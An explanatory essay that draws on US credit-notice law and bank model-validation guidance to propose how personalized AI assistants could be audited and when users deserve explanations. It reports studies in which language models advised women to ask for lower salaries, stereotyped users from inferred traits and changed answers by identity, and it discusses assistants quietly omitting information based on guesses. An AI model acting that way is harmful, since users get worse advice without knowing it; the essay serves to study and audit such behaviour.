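# Lessons from consumer credit explanation rules for auditing personalized AI assistants

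## Credit notices, bank model rules and personalized assistants

A lender in the United States that denies a credit application must tell the applicant why. Congress added this duty to federal law in 1976, so lenders have had half a century to work out which facts about a person drove a decision and how to put them in a short letter. Since 2011, bank supervisors have also set expectations for how banks test the models behind such decisions. AI assistants now also store and infer information about their users. An assistant is personalized if its answers or actions depend on such information, and its auditors face several problems that lenders faced first.

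Suppose a bank refuses someone a car loan. Within 30 days, it sends them a letter giving the reasons, such as length of residence and overdue debts. The letter may be unhelpful or even wrong, but the applicant knows about the refusal, and a bank examiner can compare the letter with the bank's records.

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four language models 80,000 times what salary a candidate should aim for in a job negotiation. They held qualifications, experience and occupation constant and changed only the candidate's first name and the matching pronouns. All four models recommended lower salaries to women, by an average of $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the gap may not carry over to those. A woman who received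 the lower figure from an assistant would see one plausible answer, with no sign of the gap and no letter explaining it.

Credit decisions and personalized assistants both raise the questions of which facts about the person changed the result and how anyone can check the company's explanation.

### The duty to give reasons

Two federal statutes govern the bank's letter. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, sets out the Act's requirements in detail. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs the files that credit bureaus and similar companies compile and sell.

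A lender must give notice when it takes adverse action, which is a decision against an applicant or borrower. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* (Ammermann, 2013) lists what counts under Regulation B. A lender takes adverse action when it refuses credit in substantially the amount or on the terms requested, unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer. Adverse action also includes refusing a request to raise a credit limit, and closing an account or worsening its terms without doing the same to all or substantially all accounts of that class.

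The lender must then send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving the application or acting on the existing account, or within 90 days of making a counteroffer that the applicant does not accept. The notice to a consumer must be in writing and include the names of the lender and its regulator, a standard statement that discrimination is illegal, and a description of what the lender did. It must also include either the specific reasons or a statement of the applicant's right to request them. Regulation B also protects businesses that apply for credit, although a company with revenue above $1 million gets the reasons only if it asks in writing.

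Regulation B calls for the principal reasons for the decision, meaning the factors that mattered most. The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

Unlike ECOA, the FCRA requires a notice only when a decision rests wholly or partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau file, though parallel duties cover some information from other third parties and from corporate affiliates. The FCRA also applies outside lending. An employer who rejects a candidate over a background report must give an FCRA notice but not an ECOA notice, because the candidate did not apply for credit. The notice must name the company that supplied the report, state that this company did not make the decision, and describe the person's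 rights to request a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute errors. If a credit score contributed to the decision, the notice must also include the score and the key factors that lowered it. The FCRA sets no deadline for the notice, but lenders usually combine it with the ECOA notice in one letter, and Ammermann notes that Regulation B's timing then applies.

A person's rights can therefore depend on how a record reached the lender. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. The lender has to name the reporting company if one supplied the history, but has to give only the ECOA reasons if the applicant supplied the rent receipts. One notice also cannot replace the other, since under the CFPB's interpretation a lender that only discloses its use of a credit report has not given a reason.

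### What Congress wanted from the reasons

The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments gave two reasons for requiring lenders to explain their decisions. First, it expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they knew they had to explain themselves, and it called the requirement "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose". Second, rejected applicants would learn where their credit standing fell short, for example because they had lived in the area only a short time, had recently changed jobs or had too much debt. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication for compliance staff, quotes the committee's passage.

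Deterrence and education place different requirements on a notice. Deterrence affects the bank before it makes a decision, so it can succeed even if the applicant throws the letter away. But the reasons must be true, and someone must be able to find out when they are not. Education requires a reader who understands the reason and can act on it. Regulation B is stricter about deterrence than education. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short or why that matters. The FCRA also aims to correct errors in the underlying file. An auditor of an assistant has to decide early which of these purposes an explanation should serve, because an explanation that helps a user can still misdescribe what the system did.

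The second regime is model risk management, a bank's system for listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models it uses to score applicants, set prices or forecast losses. It aims to catch a faulty model before the bank uses it in decisions about anyone, whereas a credit notice reaches one person after a decision. Federal bank supervisors described what they expect in guidance from 2011 and newer guidance from 2026. The central practice is effective challenge, which means critical review of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. The resulting files are for the bank's managers and government examiners, not the applicant. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

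### How an assistant comes to differ from user to user

Two people on the same version of an assistant normally use the same trained model. Personalization comes mostly from text about the user, which the surrounding software adds to a request before the model processes it. The model then bases its answer on both the request and the added text.

Custom instructions, standing notes in which users describe themselves and the kind of answers they want, are the most visible part of that material. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all offered them in late 2025, according to *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025). Assistants do not always follow them. *Offscript* used a second AI model to test whether GPT-5 Chat followed 65 instructions that real users had posted on Reddit. Two human reviewers then read the conversations that the second model had flagged. Both saw a violation in 22.2% of them,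 and at least one did in 48.1%, which suggests that even careful readers often disagree about whether an assistant did as the user asked.

Memory is the information about a user that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. ChatGPT's version began in April 2024 with saved memories, a list of separate facts such as an upcoming trip to Singapore. A year later OpenAI added a background process that picks out what seems useful from past chats without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a new version of that process as the foundation of the memory system. As of late October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region.

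OpenAI illustrates the effect with paired answers to the same request. In one example, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in an underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT returns a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what fits. With memory, it starts from the user's camera, housing and flash units and recommends one product by its part number. Here the person with the longer history gets a plainly better answer than a new user with the same equipment.

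However, memory does not always help. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared answers written with and without access to personal memories. When the prompt pushed the model to personalize aggressively, users preferred the answer without memory in 49.3% of comparisons. Under ordinary prompts, they preferred the memory version more often for GPT and Claude, and less often for Gemini. So a user can be worse off than another person, or worse off than they would have been with a blank history. An audit that makes only one of these comparisons will miss cases.

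ChatGPT shows users only some of the information that shapes a personalized answer. A list called Sources may appear under an answer, with the past chat or file that contributed to it, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. The memory summary is also incomplete. For comparison, a user can open a temporary chat in unpersonalized mode, which switches off existing memories and custom instructions. This approximates a memory-off baseline, which is how the same assistant responds to the same request when it has no information about the user. The match is not exact because OpenAI may still use limited context in rare, high-risk situations.

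Inferred traits are harder to see than anything on those lists. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the person's apartment. A separate model then sorted 143,616 claims about these people by how well the three facts supported them. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims went beyond the evidence, through stereotyping or invention. The tasks raise this figure, since describing a stranger's apartment requires invention, and the rate ranged from 27% to 59% across tasks. These numbers are therefore not error rates for ordinary use, but the gift task alone shows that models guess about people even when they could rely on the facts they were given.

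Such guesses matter when they change an answer that should not depend on them. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 both responded differently to users of different identities in all five areas of use it tested, including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits. Their answers were especially sensitive to age, religion, region of birth and region of residence. These differences do not require a memory feature. In the salary experiment, a name and a pronoun in the request were enough, so switching memory off removes the stored facts but does not prevent the inferences.

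Finally, two users may be on different versions of the product. Software companies routinely run experiments in which a random share of users gets a changed model or changed background instructions, and users generally cannot tell which group they are in. Staged releases have a similar effect. OpenAI released its June 2026 memory system first to paying Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, with other countries and free accounts to follow over the next weeks. During that time, two people with identical histories could get different answers simply because only one of them had the new system. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, so such differences could affect many people.

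### The law at the end of 2026

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). Two were circulars on credit decisions made by algorithms. In the earlier one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022), the Bureau had said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons.

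The withdrawal removed the Bureau's reading of the rule but left the rule in place. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Bureau described guidance as generally non-binding and the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The ECOA and Regulation B still require lenders to give reasons, and the official interpretation still ties those reasons to the factors that the lender actually used. Regulation B changed on July 21, 2026, but the three amendments listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) do not affect credit notices. The CFPB itself is now less likely to act against lenders. The Bureau announced in its 2025 notice that it was cutting back enforcement to what statutes require, and it pointed to the states, the Federal Trade Commission and the bank supervisors as authorities with overlapping powers.

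Assistants are mostly not subject to any equivalent of the credit notice requirement. Whether a notice is due depends more on who is speaking than on what is said. According to the CFPB, a lender that reviews a consumer's details and says it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy has denied an application, even if the consumer was only asking where they stood. The same should hold when the lender's own chatbot delivers the message. If a general-purpose assistant tells the consumer the same thing, no notice is due, because the company behind it is not the prospective lender. Laws against unfair and deceptive practices do apply to that company, but they do not require it to send anyone a list of reasons.

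Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. These duties still concern decisions, and salary advice that is $5,000 too low doesn't formally deny anyone anything.

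### Where the comparison strains

| | Credit decision | Assistant's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One score or a yes or no, from a known list of factors | Open text that can differ in content, emphasis and omissions |
| Outcome | Repayment or default, known for the loans the bank makes | Usually none that anyone records |
| Repeatability | The same application gets the same score | The same request can get different answers |
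| Duty to give reasons | ECOA and FCRA | Mostly none |

When an assistant answers in open text, it is hard to decide what to compare. Born and colleagues could compare salaries because they asked the models for a number, but much of what they found was not about salary. When asked to rank 25 terms of employment, the models ranked parental leave and remote work higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. A check of the salary figures alone would have missed this, and each ranking looks like reasonable advice on its own.

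A lender can wait two years, see who repaid and drop any factor that did not predict repayment. This test is incomplete because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An assistant's advice is harder to test because nobody normally records whether the user took it or what happened as a result. Born and colleagues concede that they cannot show effects on careers without studies that follow people over time.

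The first difference an individual user would notice is randomness. Models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same user can get two different answers. In the salary experiment, the gap between men and women, divided by the spread of the answers, ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 across the four models. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a man who compares one answer with one woman's answer will have the higher number about 54% of the time at the low end of that range and 65% at the high end. Two friends comparing answers could easily see the reverse of the true pattern. Born and colleagues ran 20,000 queries on each model to measure the gap.

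## Deciding which differences between users need a reason

Two users who send an assistant the same request will often get different answers, and most of the differences are harmless. An auditor has to decide which differences need a reason. Lenders have a smaller version of this problem, since their customers get different amounts, rates and fees, but lenders have to explain only some of these differences. Most disputes over which ones they must explain have been about what to compare a person's treatment with.

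### Refusals, counteroffers and account changes

For a new application, Regulation B uses the applicant's request as the baseline for judging the lender's offer. If someone asks for a six-year used-car loan and accepts a four-year counteroffer, a lender that sent only the counteroffer doesn't have to give reasons under ECOA, even if the borrower took the worse terms because nobody else would lend. Consumer Compliance Outlook notes that a lender can instead put the counteroffer and an adverse action notice in one letter within the first 30 days, and then has nothing further to send.

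A lender that changes existing accounts owes no notice if it changes every account of the same class. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* describes a lender that closes accounts with credit limits under $400 and keeps those with higher limits open. That lender owes notices, even though it treated all its low-limit accounts alike. So a company cannot avoid giving notice just by calling the people it singled out a class.

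Some lenders sent existing customers no notices, and card issuers closed more than 10 million accounts in 2020, according to the CFPB's advisory opinion *Revocations or Unfavorable Changes to the Terms of Existing Credit Arrangements* (2022). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists the opinion among those the Bureau withdrew in 2025. But Regulation B's own definition of an applicant covers anyone who has received credit.

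The CFPB's text of the regulation also lists actions that need no notice:

- The customer expressly agreed to the change.
- The lender acted because the account was inactive or the customer was behind on payments. (If the customer was late in the past but has since caught up, a notice is generally due.)
- The lender declined a purchase at the till, for example because the card had expired or the pattern of spending suggested fraud.
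- The law forbids the loan, or the lender does not offer that type of credit. Refusing the interest rate or down payment that the applicant asked for is still adverse action.

Several of these exceptions suit an assistant. A user who asks for brief answers in a custom instruction has agreed to them. A feature that nobody in a country can use resembles a type of credit that the lender does not offer, and a new model that changes everyone's answers resembles a change to a whole class of accounts. Staged releases and random experiments are harder to classify. They affect only some users, so they would not count as changes to a whole class, but the reason for the difference would be chance or location, not information the assistant has about the person. An audit of personalization should record them separately.

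### When a question becomes an application

Assistant users rarely apply for anything. They ask questions, as do many people who call a bank. The CFPB's interpretation treats a call as an application if the lender evaluates information about the caller, decides to decline and tells them so. The test depends on the lender's response, "not on what the consumer says or asks".

In one of the Bureau's examples, a man calls about a loan for vacant land, states his income and the price, and asks whether he qualifies. The employee describes the general lending policies, explains that a decision would require reviewing all his qualifications, and offers to send a form. This is only an inquiry. In another example, a loan officer asks for the make and price of a car and the size of the down payment, then quotes a rate. This is also an inquiry, because the officer used the facts to find the right rate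 and did not turn anyone down. A lender's practice counts for more than its stated procedure. If its policy requires written forms but its staff also decide on oral requests, it accepts oral applications.

An auditor can likewise ask whether an assistant assessed the user or gave general information. Suppose a user asks about chest pain. A list of warning signs and advice on when to call an ambulance is general information. But if the assistant uses the user's age and an earlier remark about panic attacks to conclude that the cause is probably anxiety, it has assessed the user, whatever its maker calls the feature.

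Under the credit test, a lender's duty to explain begins when it communicates a refusal. An audit of assistants should drop this condition, because an assistant can decline part of a request without saying so, by leaving material out. An audit that required an explicit refusal would miss those cases.

### Safeco v. Burr and the neutral score

The FCRA also covers insurance. An insurer must give notice if it increases a charge based on a credit report, but a new customer has no earlier price to compare. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what baseline to use when judging whether a new customer's price is an increase.

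GEICO sold car insurance through four companies, with the lowest rates for the safest customers. At first it sent notices to all applicants who did not get its "preferred" policies. Later it worked out what each applicant would have been offered with a neutral credit score, one calculated without credit history, and notified only those who would have paid less. Ajene Edo received a standard policy at more than the best rate. GEICO sent no notice because Edo would have received the same offer with a neutral score, and Edo sued. Another insurer, Safeco, sent no notices to new customers because it believed that a first price could never be an increase.

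The U.S. Supreme Court first rejected Safeco's view. It used the government's example of a gas station owner who charges a driver he dislikes more than the posted price. The owner has increased the price, even if the driver has never stopped there before.

Next, the Court read "based on" to mean that the credit report must have made a difference. If a driver's accident record is so bad that every insurer would charge the top rate, that rate is not "based on" the credit report, even if the insurer looked at it. Edo could still argue that a better report would have meant a lower price, so the Court had to choose a baseline.

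The government and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued for notice whenever a more favorable credit report would have produced a lower rate. GEICO argued for notice only when the applicant's rate was higher than the rate for a neutral score, which is the rate the insurer would charge if it ignored credit. Suppose an insurer charges $900 when it ignores credit, $700 to someone with perfect credit and $800 to a particular applicant. The applicant would get a notice under the government's approach, because perfect credit would have saved them $100, but not under GEICO's, because they pay $100 less than if the insurer had ignored their credit.

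The U.S. Supreme Court chose the neutral score as the baseline, asking whether the consumer's rate "actually suffered" when the company looked at the report. It conceded that this leaves a loophole, since an applicant who is charged $800 because of an error in the credit file, when the correct price is $700, may never find out. But only a minority of customers get the best rates, so the government's baseline would have required notices to most people, and the Court expected those notices to "go the way of junk mail".

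When a customer renews, the baseline becomes their previous price. A customer who paid $700 last year and pays $800 this year because of worse credit has had an increase, even though $800 is still below the neutral price of $900. If the price stays the same, the insurer doesn't need to send a second notice.

GEICO therefore owed Edo nothing. Safeco had misread the statute but not recklessly, so it also won.

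Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, agreed with the outcome but objected to the majority's baseline. Companies may choose their own neutral score, and Stevens expected many to set it low because people with no credit history are often poor risks. Anyone above that score could then pay more because of their credit record without being told. Stevens also described an insurer that rejects every applicant without a credit report. Its neutral outcome is no insurance, so any price it offers, however inflated, counts as an improvement. Even the New York law on applicants without credit information, which the majority cites in support of neutral scores, lets the insurer define "neutral."

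### The memory-off baseline as a neutral score

The memory-off baseline asks the Safeco question of an assistant: did this user do worse because the assistant knew something about them? It works well when stored information takes something away. If a user with no history would have read about a serious drug interaction and this user did not, the auditor has found a loss and its probable cause. (Running such comparisons reliably is a separate task.)

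The comparison fails when memory helps nearly everyone, as it would with requests like the one about underwater photography. Suppose a reviewer scores the assistant's answers out of ten, giving 5 without memory, 9 with memory for most users, and 6 with memory for users whose histories are in Spanish. Every personalized answer beats the baseline, so the audit finds nothing wrong, and Stevens's objection applies here too.

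The company also controls the memory-off version. If it neglects that version, or removes more than the stored facts, personalized answers will look better by comparison. So an auditor should agree on the baseline before testing and check that a user without memory gets a competent answer. The auditor also needs to compare the personalized answers with those given to other users who have the same needs.

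When GEICO set credit history aside, it still used the driving record, and nobody disputed that driving should affect the price of car insurance. A memory-off test still leaves in whatever the request reveals, which can include facts that should not count, such as the first names in the salary experiment.

Premiums are also in dollars, so anyone can tell which is higher. To compare an assistant's answers, an auditor needs a measure for each kind of request, such as the number of serious side effects mentioned or whether the answer advised seeing a doctor. Without one, the auditor can report only that two answers differ.

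The Court's rule for renewals may be more useful to an auditor than its rule for new customers. Suppose an assistant gives someone frank answers about medication for months, then gives more guarded ones after they mention a diagnosis. The earlier answers are a better baseline than answers from an assistant with no history with that person, provided that the auditor uses the same model version for the earlier and later answers.

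### Comparing customers with one another

By 2003, lenders were increasingly approving people with weak credit and charging them more. A borrower who accepted such a counteroffer got no adverse action notice. A Senate committee saw this as a problem because the notice was the main way to discover mistakes in credit files. Congress ordered a new notice, and the Federal Reserve Board and FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Risk-Based Pricing Regulations* (2010) set out who gets it.

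Under this rule, a lender must notify a consumer if, because of a credit report, it gives them materially worse terms than the best ones available to "a substantial proportion" of its customers. The baseline is therefore the terms other customers get, which is closer to what the government argued for in Safeco than to what the Court adopted, although the rule covers only consumer credit.

The Federal Reserve Board and FTC let lenders use the obvious method, comparing each customer's terms with everyone else's, but concluded that many lenders could not carry it out. A lender would have to find similar past loans, adjust for changes in interest rates and in its own customers, and set aside any difference that did not come from the credit report. If two mortgages differ in interest rate, down payment and fees, it is unclear which is worse. The agencies therefore told lenders to compare a single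 term, usually the annual percentage rate, and offered alternatives to comparing customers' terms directly.

The first substitute is a score cutoff. The lender finds the credit score that about 40% of its customers meet or exceed and notifies everyone below it. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), about 40% of a card issuer's customers score 720 or more, so an applicant with 700 gets a notice. If more than 40% of customers get the best rate, the lender may notify fewer people. For a lender with 80% of customers on the lowest rate and 80% of scores at or above 750, the cutoff is 750, and an applicant with 740 gets a notice. A borrower with no score always gets a notice. The lender must recalculate the cutoff at least every two years.

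This method takes little work because the lender never checks the terms it actually gave, but that also leads to mistakes in both directions. An applicant with a score of 700 who got the best rate still receives a warning, and one with a score of 730 who got a worse rate does not.

Lenders that sort customers into price tiers can use the tiers to decide who gets a notice. If the rates are 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%, everyone charged more than 8% gets one. If there are nine tiers, customers in the six highest-rate tiers get one.

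The last substitute is to give applicants their credit score, with context, whatever terms they receive. The Federal Reserve Board and FTC allowed this but refused to let lenders send the pricing notice to everyone. They argued that a universal notice would weaken the warning to people who had received worse terms, and would entitle every applicant to an extra free credit report. A score disclosure can go to everyone and still be accurate because it doesn't include a claim that the recipient was treated worse.

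The FTC (2015) alleged that the mobile phone company Sprint broke the rule when it put customers with lower credit scores into a program that cost an extra $7.99 a month. The rule applied because Sprint billed customers after they had used its service, which is a form of credit. Many of Sprint's notices omitted required information that could have alerted people to errors in their credit reports. The notices also often arrived after customers could no longer leave without paying an early termination fee. The FTC compared the program to a deli that charges one customer $8 for a sandwich and another $15.99 for the same order.

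Sprint agreed to pay $2.95 million, send corrected notices, and in future give customers notice within five days of sign-up or in time to avoid the recurring charge. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and said its letters had included almost all the relevant information, according to FierceWireless' *Sprint to pay $2.95M to settle FTC charges*. Design World reported that the penalty was the largest under the rule at the time and would go to the US Treasury, not to the customers.

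Auditors of assistants could usefully copy the score cutoff by basing the trigger for an explanation on inputs rather than outputs. They could require an explanation whenever a stored fact about health, age or money is added to a request on a medical or financial subject, without comparing any answers. Like the score cutoff, this rule would flag some users who lost nothing. It would also miss traits that the model infers but that were never stored. If a company sorts users into a few modes, such as a restricted one for suspected minors, auditors could use tiers and require an explanation for everyone outside the full mode. ChatGPT's memory summary resembles the score disclosure because it shows users something about their file without showing whether any answer got worse.

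### Six cases

Credit law suggests a rule of thumb for assistants. An explanation is due when information about the user changed the result, the change could deprive the user of something that matters, and the user did not ask for the change. The table applies this rule to six invented cases.

| What the assistant does | Explain it to the user? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a question about sleeping pills because it infers that the user is 15 | Yes | It assessed the person and said no, and the inference may be wrong |
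| Gives a shorter answer because the user asked for brevity | No | The user agreed to it |
| Recommends only cheap laptops because it infers a low income | Yes | The user cannot see the options that a guess removed |
| Omits a serious side effect because the user once mentioned health anxiety | Yes, in the answer itself | The user may act on an incomplete answer |
| Adopts a more casual tone to match the user's messages | No | The content is the same |
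| Quotes a higher price because of the user's shopping history | Yes, before the purchase | The user pays more |

The refusal would need no personal explanation if the assistant refused everyone, though a short statement of the policy would still help. Credit law would also require no explanation for a refusal that the law itself requires. That exception is risky here, because a law that protects minors applies only if the user is a minor, and the assistant only guessed the user's age. An adult should learn of the guess so they can correct it.

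An auditor should look at what information is missing from an answer, because length alone is a poor basis for requiring a reason. If the assistant shortens its instructions because it infers that the user has little education, and drops a step, that difference needs a reason, as the side effect does.

Product recommendations vary most in how much explanation they need. When the assistant picks a part that fits a camera the user owns, a label naming the source of that information is enough. If it narrows the options based on a guess about the user's income, it should explain why, because the guess may be wrong and the user doesn't know it is limiting the choices. No explanation would be necessary if the user had set a budget.

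If an assistant leaves out some serious but rare risks of a drug because of an earlier conversation, it could tell the user so and offer to list them. The user then knows that the answer is incomplete and can decide whether to see the list. Naming the side effects outright to an anxious user could defeat the purpose of leaving them out. The Sprint case is a reason to tell the user at once, because an explanation is too late after the user has taken the drug.

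The case for giving a user an individual explanation is weakest when the difference is in tone, but an auditor should still record tone. If the assistant is consistently more condescending to older users, the auditor will see the pattern only by comparing age groups.

Price differences are the closest to what existing law covers, although Regulation B and the pricing rule apply to credit and would not cover a cash purchase. Comparing prices against a single baseline is not enough. Suppose a shop's assistant offers a jacket for $100 to visitors without a profile, $85 to most known customers and $95 to one known customer. That customer pays $5 less than they would with the assistant's memory off but $10 more than most other known customers, and they should be told that they are paying more.

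### A broad or a narrow trigger

The argument for a broader trigger is that users cannot contest differences they never hear about. Stevens accepted the government's view that consumers generally benefit from notices, however common the notices are. A broad duty also requires the company to be able to account for small differences as well as large ones. Notice matters more for assistants than for insurers, because a driver can get a second quote, while few people ask an assistant the same medical question under two identities.

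The argument for a narrow trigger is that a broad one would produce too many explanations. A borrower may receive a handful of credit notices in a decade, but someone who sends an assistant 20 requests a day could receive 20 daily explanations, most of them about trivial matters. That user would soon stop reading them, as the U.S. Supreme Court feared, and would miss the one about the side effect. Frequent explanations would also show private facts on screen, where a colleague or relative might see them.

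The opinions in Safeco contain no measurements that would settle this. The majority admitted it did not know how often people would miss errors under its baseline, and Stevens declined to speculate about whether frequent notices go unread. A company that runs an assistant can find out by showing different numbers of explanations to different users and measuring how many they open and how many errors they correct.

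Until someone has done this, the narrow trigger is the better default for messages that interrupt the user, and the broad one is better for the company's own records. An assistant could also give reasons on request, as Regulation B lets lenders do. A "why this answer?" button could do this for product choices and other visible differences, but it would not help with the omitted side effect, because a user who does not know anything is missing has no reason to press it.

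## Keeping records and arranging independent testing

A company that explains few differences to its users can still record all of them. With good records, an auditor can investigate a complaint months later and find out which version of the assistant answered, what information it had about the user and what it wrote. Someone other than the developers also has to test the system and be able to get it changed. In 2011, US bank supervisors set out how banks should document their models and have them independently tested. A year later, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion after its reviewers approved a risk model before their questions about it were resolved.

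### The 2011 procedure

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7, in 2011. It defines a model as a method that turns data into a quantitative estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

Suppose a bank builds a model to score applicants for car loans. It first adds the model to an inventory, a central list of every model in use, under development or recently retired. The entry lists the model's purpose, any limits on its use, its inputs and their sources, and any other models that feed into it. It also lists the people responsible for building and testing the model, and the dates of past and planned tests. A variation that needs its own testing, such as a version for used cars, gets a separate entry.

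The developers write documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected some developers to see little value in this work, so they told banks to offer incentives for it.

Before the bank uses the model, validators check that it performs as expected for its intended use. They should not have built the model or have a stake in whether it passes. Developers may run some of the tests if an independent reviewer examines their work and adds further checks. If the validators find serious problems, the bank should not use the model, or should tightly limit its use, until the developers fix them.

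Validation has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: validators review the design, the data and the choice of variables. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the score moves by a reasonable amount. At a lender, this review should cover the procedure that selects the reasons for adverse action notices.
- Outcomes analysis: validators compare predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of a group would default and 9% did, the bank looks for the cause. Loans take years to run, so the bank also needs early signs, such as missed first payments.
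- Ongoing monitoring: staff check that the data and code are still correct, log every change to the code, and compare the results with those of other models. They also study overrides, the cases where employees ignored or reversed the model's output. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs work.

The bank reviews each model at least once a year and validates it again after any material change.

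Effective challenge also requires that reviewers have an incentive to report the flaws they find. Their influence is hard to judge from an organization chart, so the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for cases in which a review led the bank to change a model. Internal auditors then check whether the reviewers are doing their job.

A bank that buys a model remains responsible for testing it. The vendor should explain how it built the model, provide test results and state the model's limits. Vendors often keep their code secret, so the bank may have to rely more on changing the inputs and watching the outputs. The bank should also record any customization, monitor results for its own customers, and have a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product.

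### The London Whale

JPMorgan had a Model Review Group for this work and a reputation for managing risk well. In early 2012, London traders in its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's excess deposits, increased a portfolio of credit derivatives from about $51 billion to $157 billion in face value. These positions, called the "whale trades" because of their size, had lost more than $6.2 billion by December. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated, described the models' role in a letter to bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

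The office had to keep its value at risk (VaR) below a limit. VaR estimates how much a portfolio could lose in a day in ordinary markets, at a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, losses should exceed the estimate on about 5 days in 100.

In the summer of 2011, the office's head of credit and equity trading asked its analyst Patrick Hagan to create new VaR models that would give lower figures. In January 2012, the office exceeded both its own VaR limit and the bank-wide limit for four days in a row. Its staff then hurried one of Hagan's models through approval, predicting that it would lower the portfolio's VaR by 44%. The Model Review Group approved it despite open questions about how it worked and how the office would run it. VaR fell by half on the first day. The portfolio was as risky as before, but the traders now had room under the limit to keep buying.

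Staff had to type trading data into the new model's spreadsheets by hand, which led to errors. Corrections to the formulas caused further problems, and the model understated the risk. In May, after billions of dollars in losses, JPMorgan restored the old model and the office's VaR nearly doubled.

The office had good reason to re-examine the bank's standard model. Hagan told investigators that losses should have exceeded the VaR used for regulatory purposes on at least 5 days in 100, but had not done so once in the previous year. However, the people who commissioned the replacement wanted a lower figure. The Federal Reserve and OCC had warned in 2011 that users of a model are less likely to question results that favor them.

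The office also disregarded a model that was right. In February 2012, the bank's measure of losses in a bad year showed that the office could lose $6.3 billion, but one of the office's senior risk managers called the result "garbage."

The OCC then examined how JPMorgan managed its VaR models across the bank. It found 40 in use that the bank's own reviewers had rejected. The bank used another model for several years even though its Model Review Group had never finished reviewing it, because the developers did not send the documents the group requested. The reviewers did not take the problem to senior management. They approved other models despite finding significant flaws, which the OCC took as a sign that they lacked standing within the bank. The OCC fined JPMorgan $300 million for unsafe and unsound practices (OCC, 2013). The failures it listed included inadequate development and implementation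 of models, as well as poor oversight of the traders and weak controls on how the bank valued its trades.

Levin was arguing for stricter capital rules, so he had reason to emphasize the models. The traders' false valuations also mattered, because correcting them added $660 million to the first-quarter losses.

An auditor of an assistant can easily repeat the OCC's check on disapproved models by comparing the versions that the company's reviewers rejected with the versions that users received. For each major change, the auditor should also find out who asked for it and what result they expected. A new memory system needs more review than usual if it happens to bring a worrying measurement back under its limit.

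### What changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All sizes, with less expected of banks that use few models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
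| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed schedule |
| Use before validation | Possible if validation is not feasible, with other controls | Also possible for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Vendor models | Test results from the vendor and a contingency plan | Understanding and monitoring the model, with no mention of a contingency plan |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

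The 2011 guidance was never formally binding, but it referred repeatedly to what supervisors expected. The new guidance states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. The FDIC's summary, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Examiners can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They would therefore not criticize a bank just for missing an annual review, but could object if it kept relying on a broken model.

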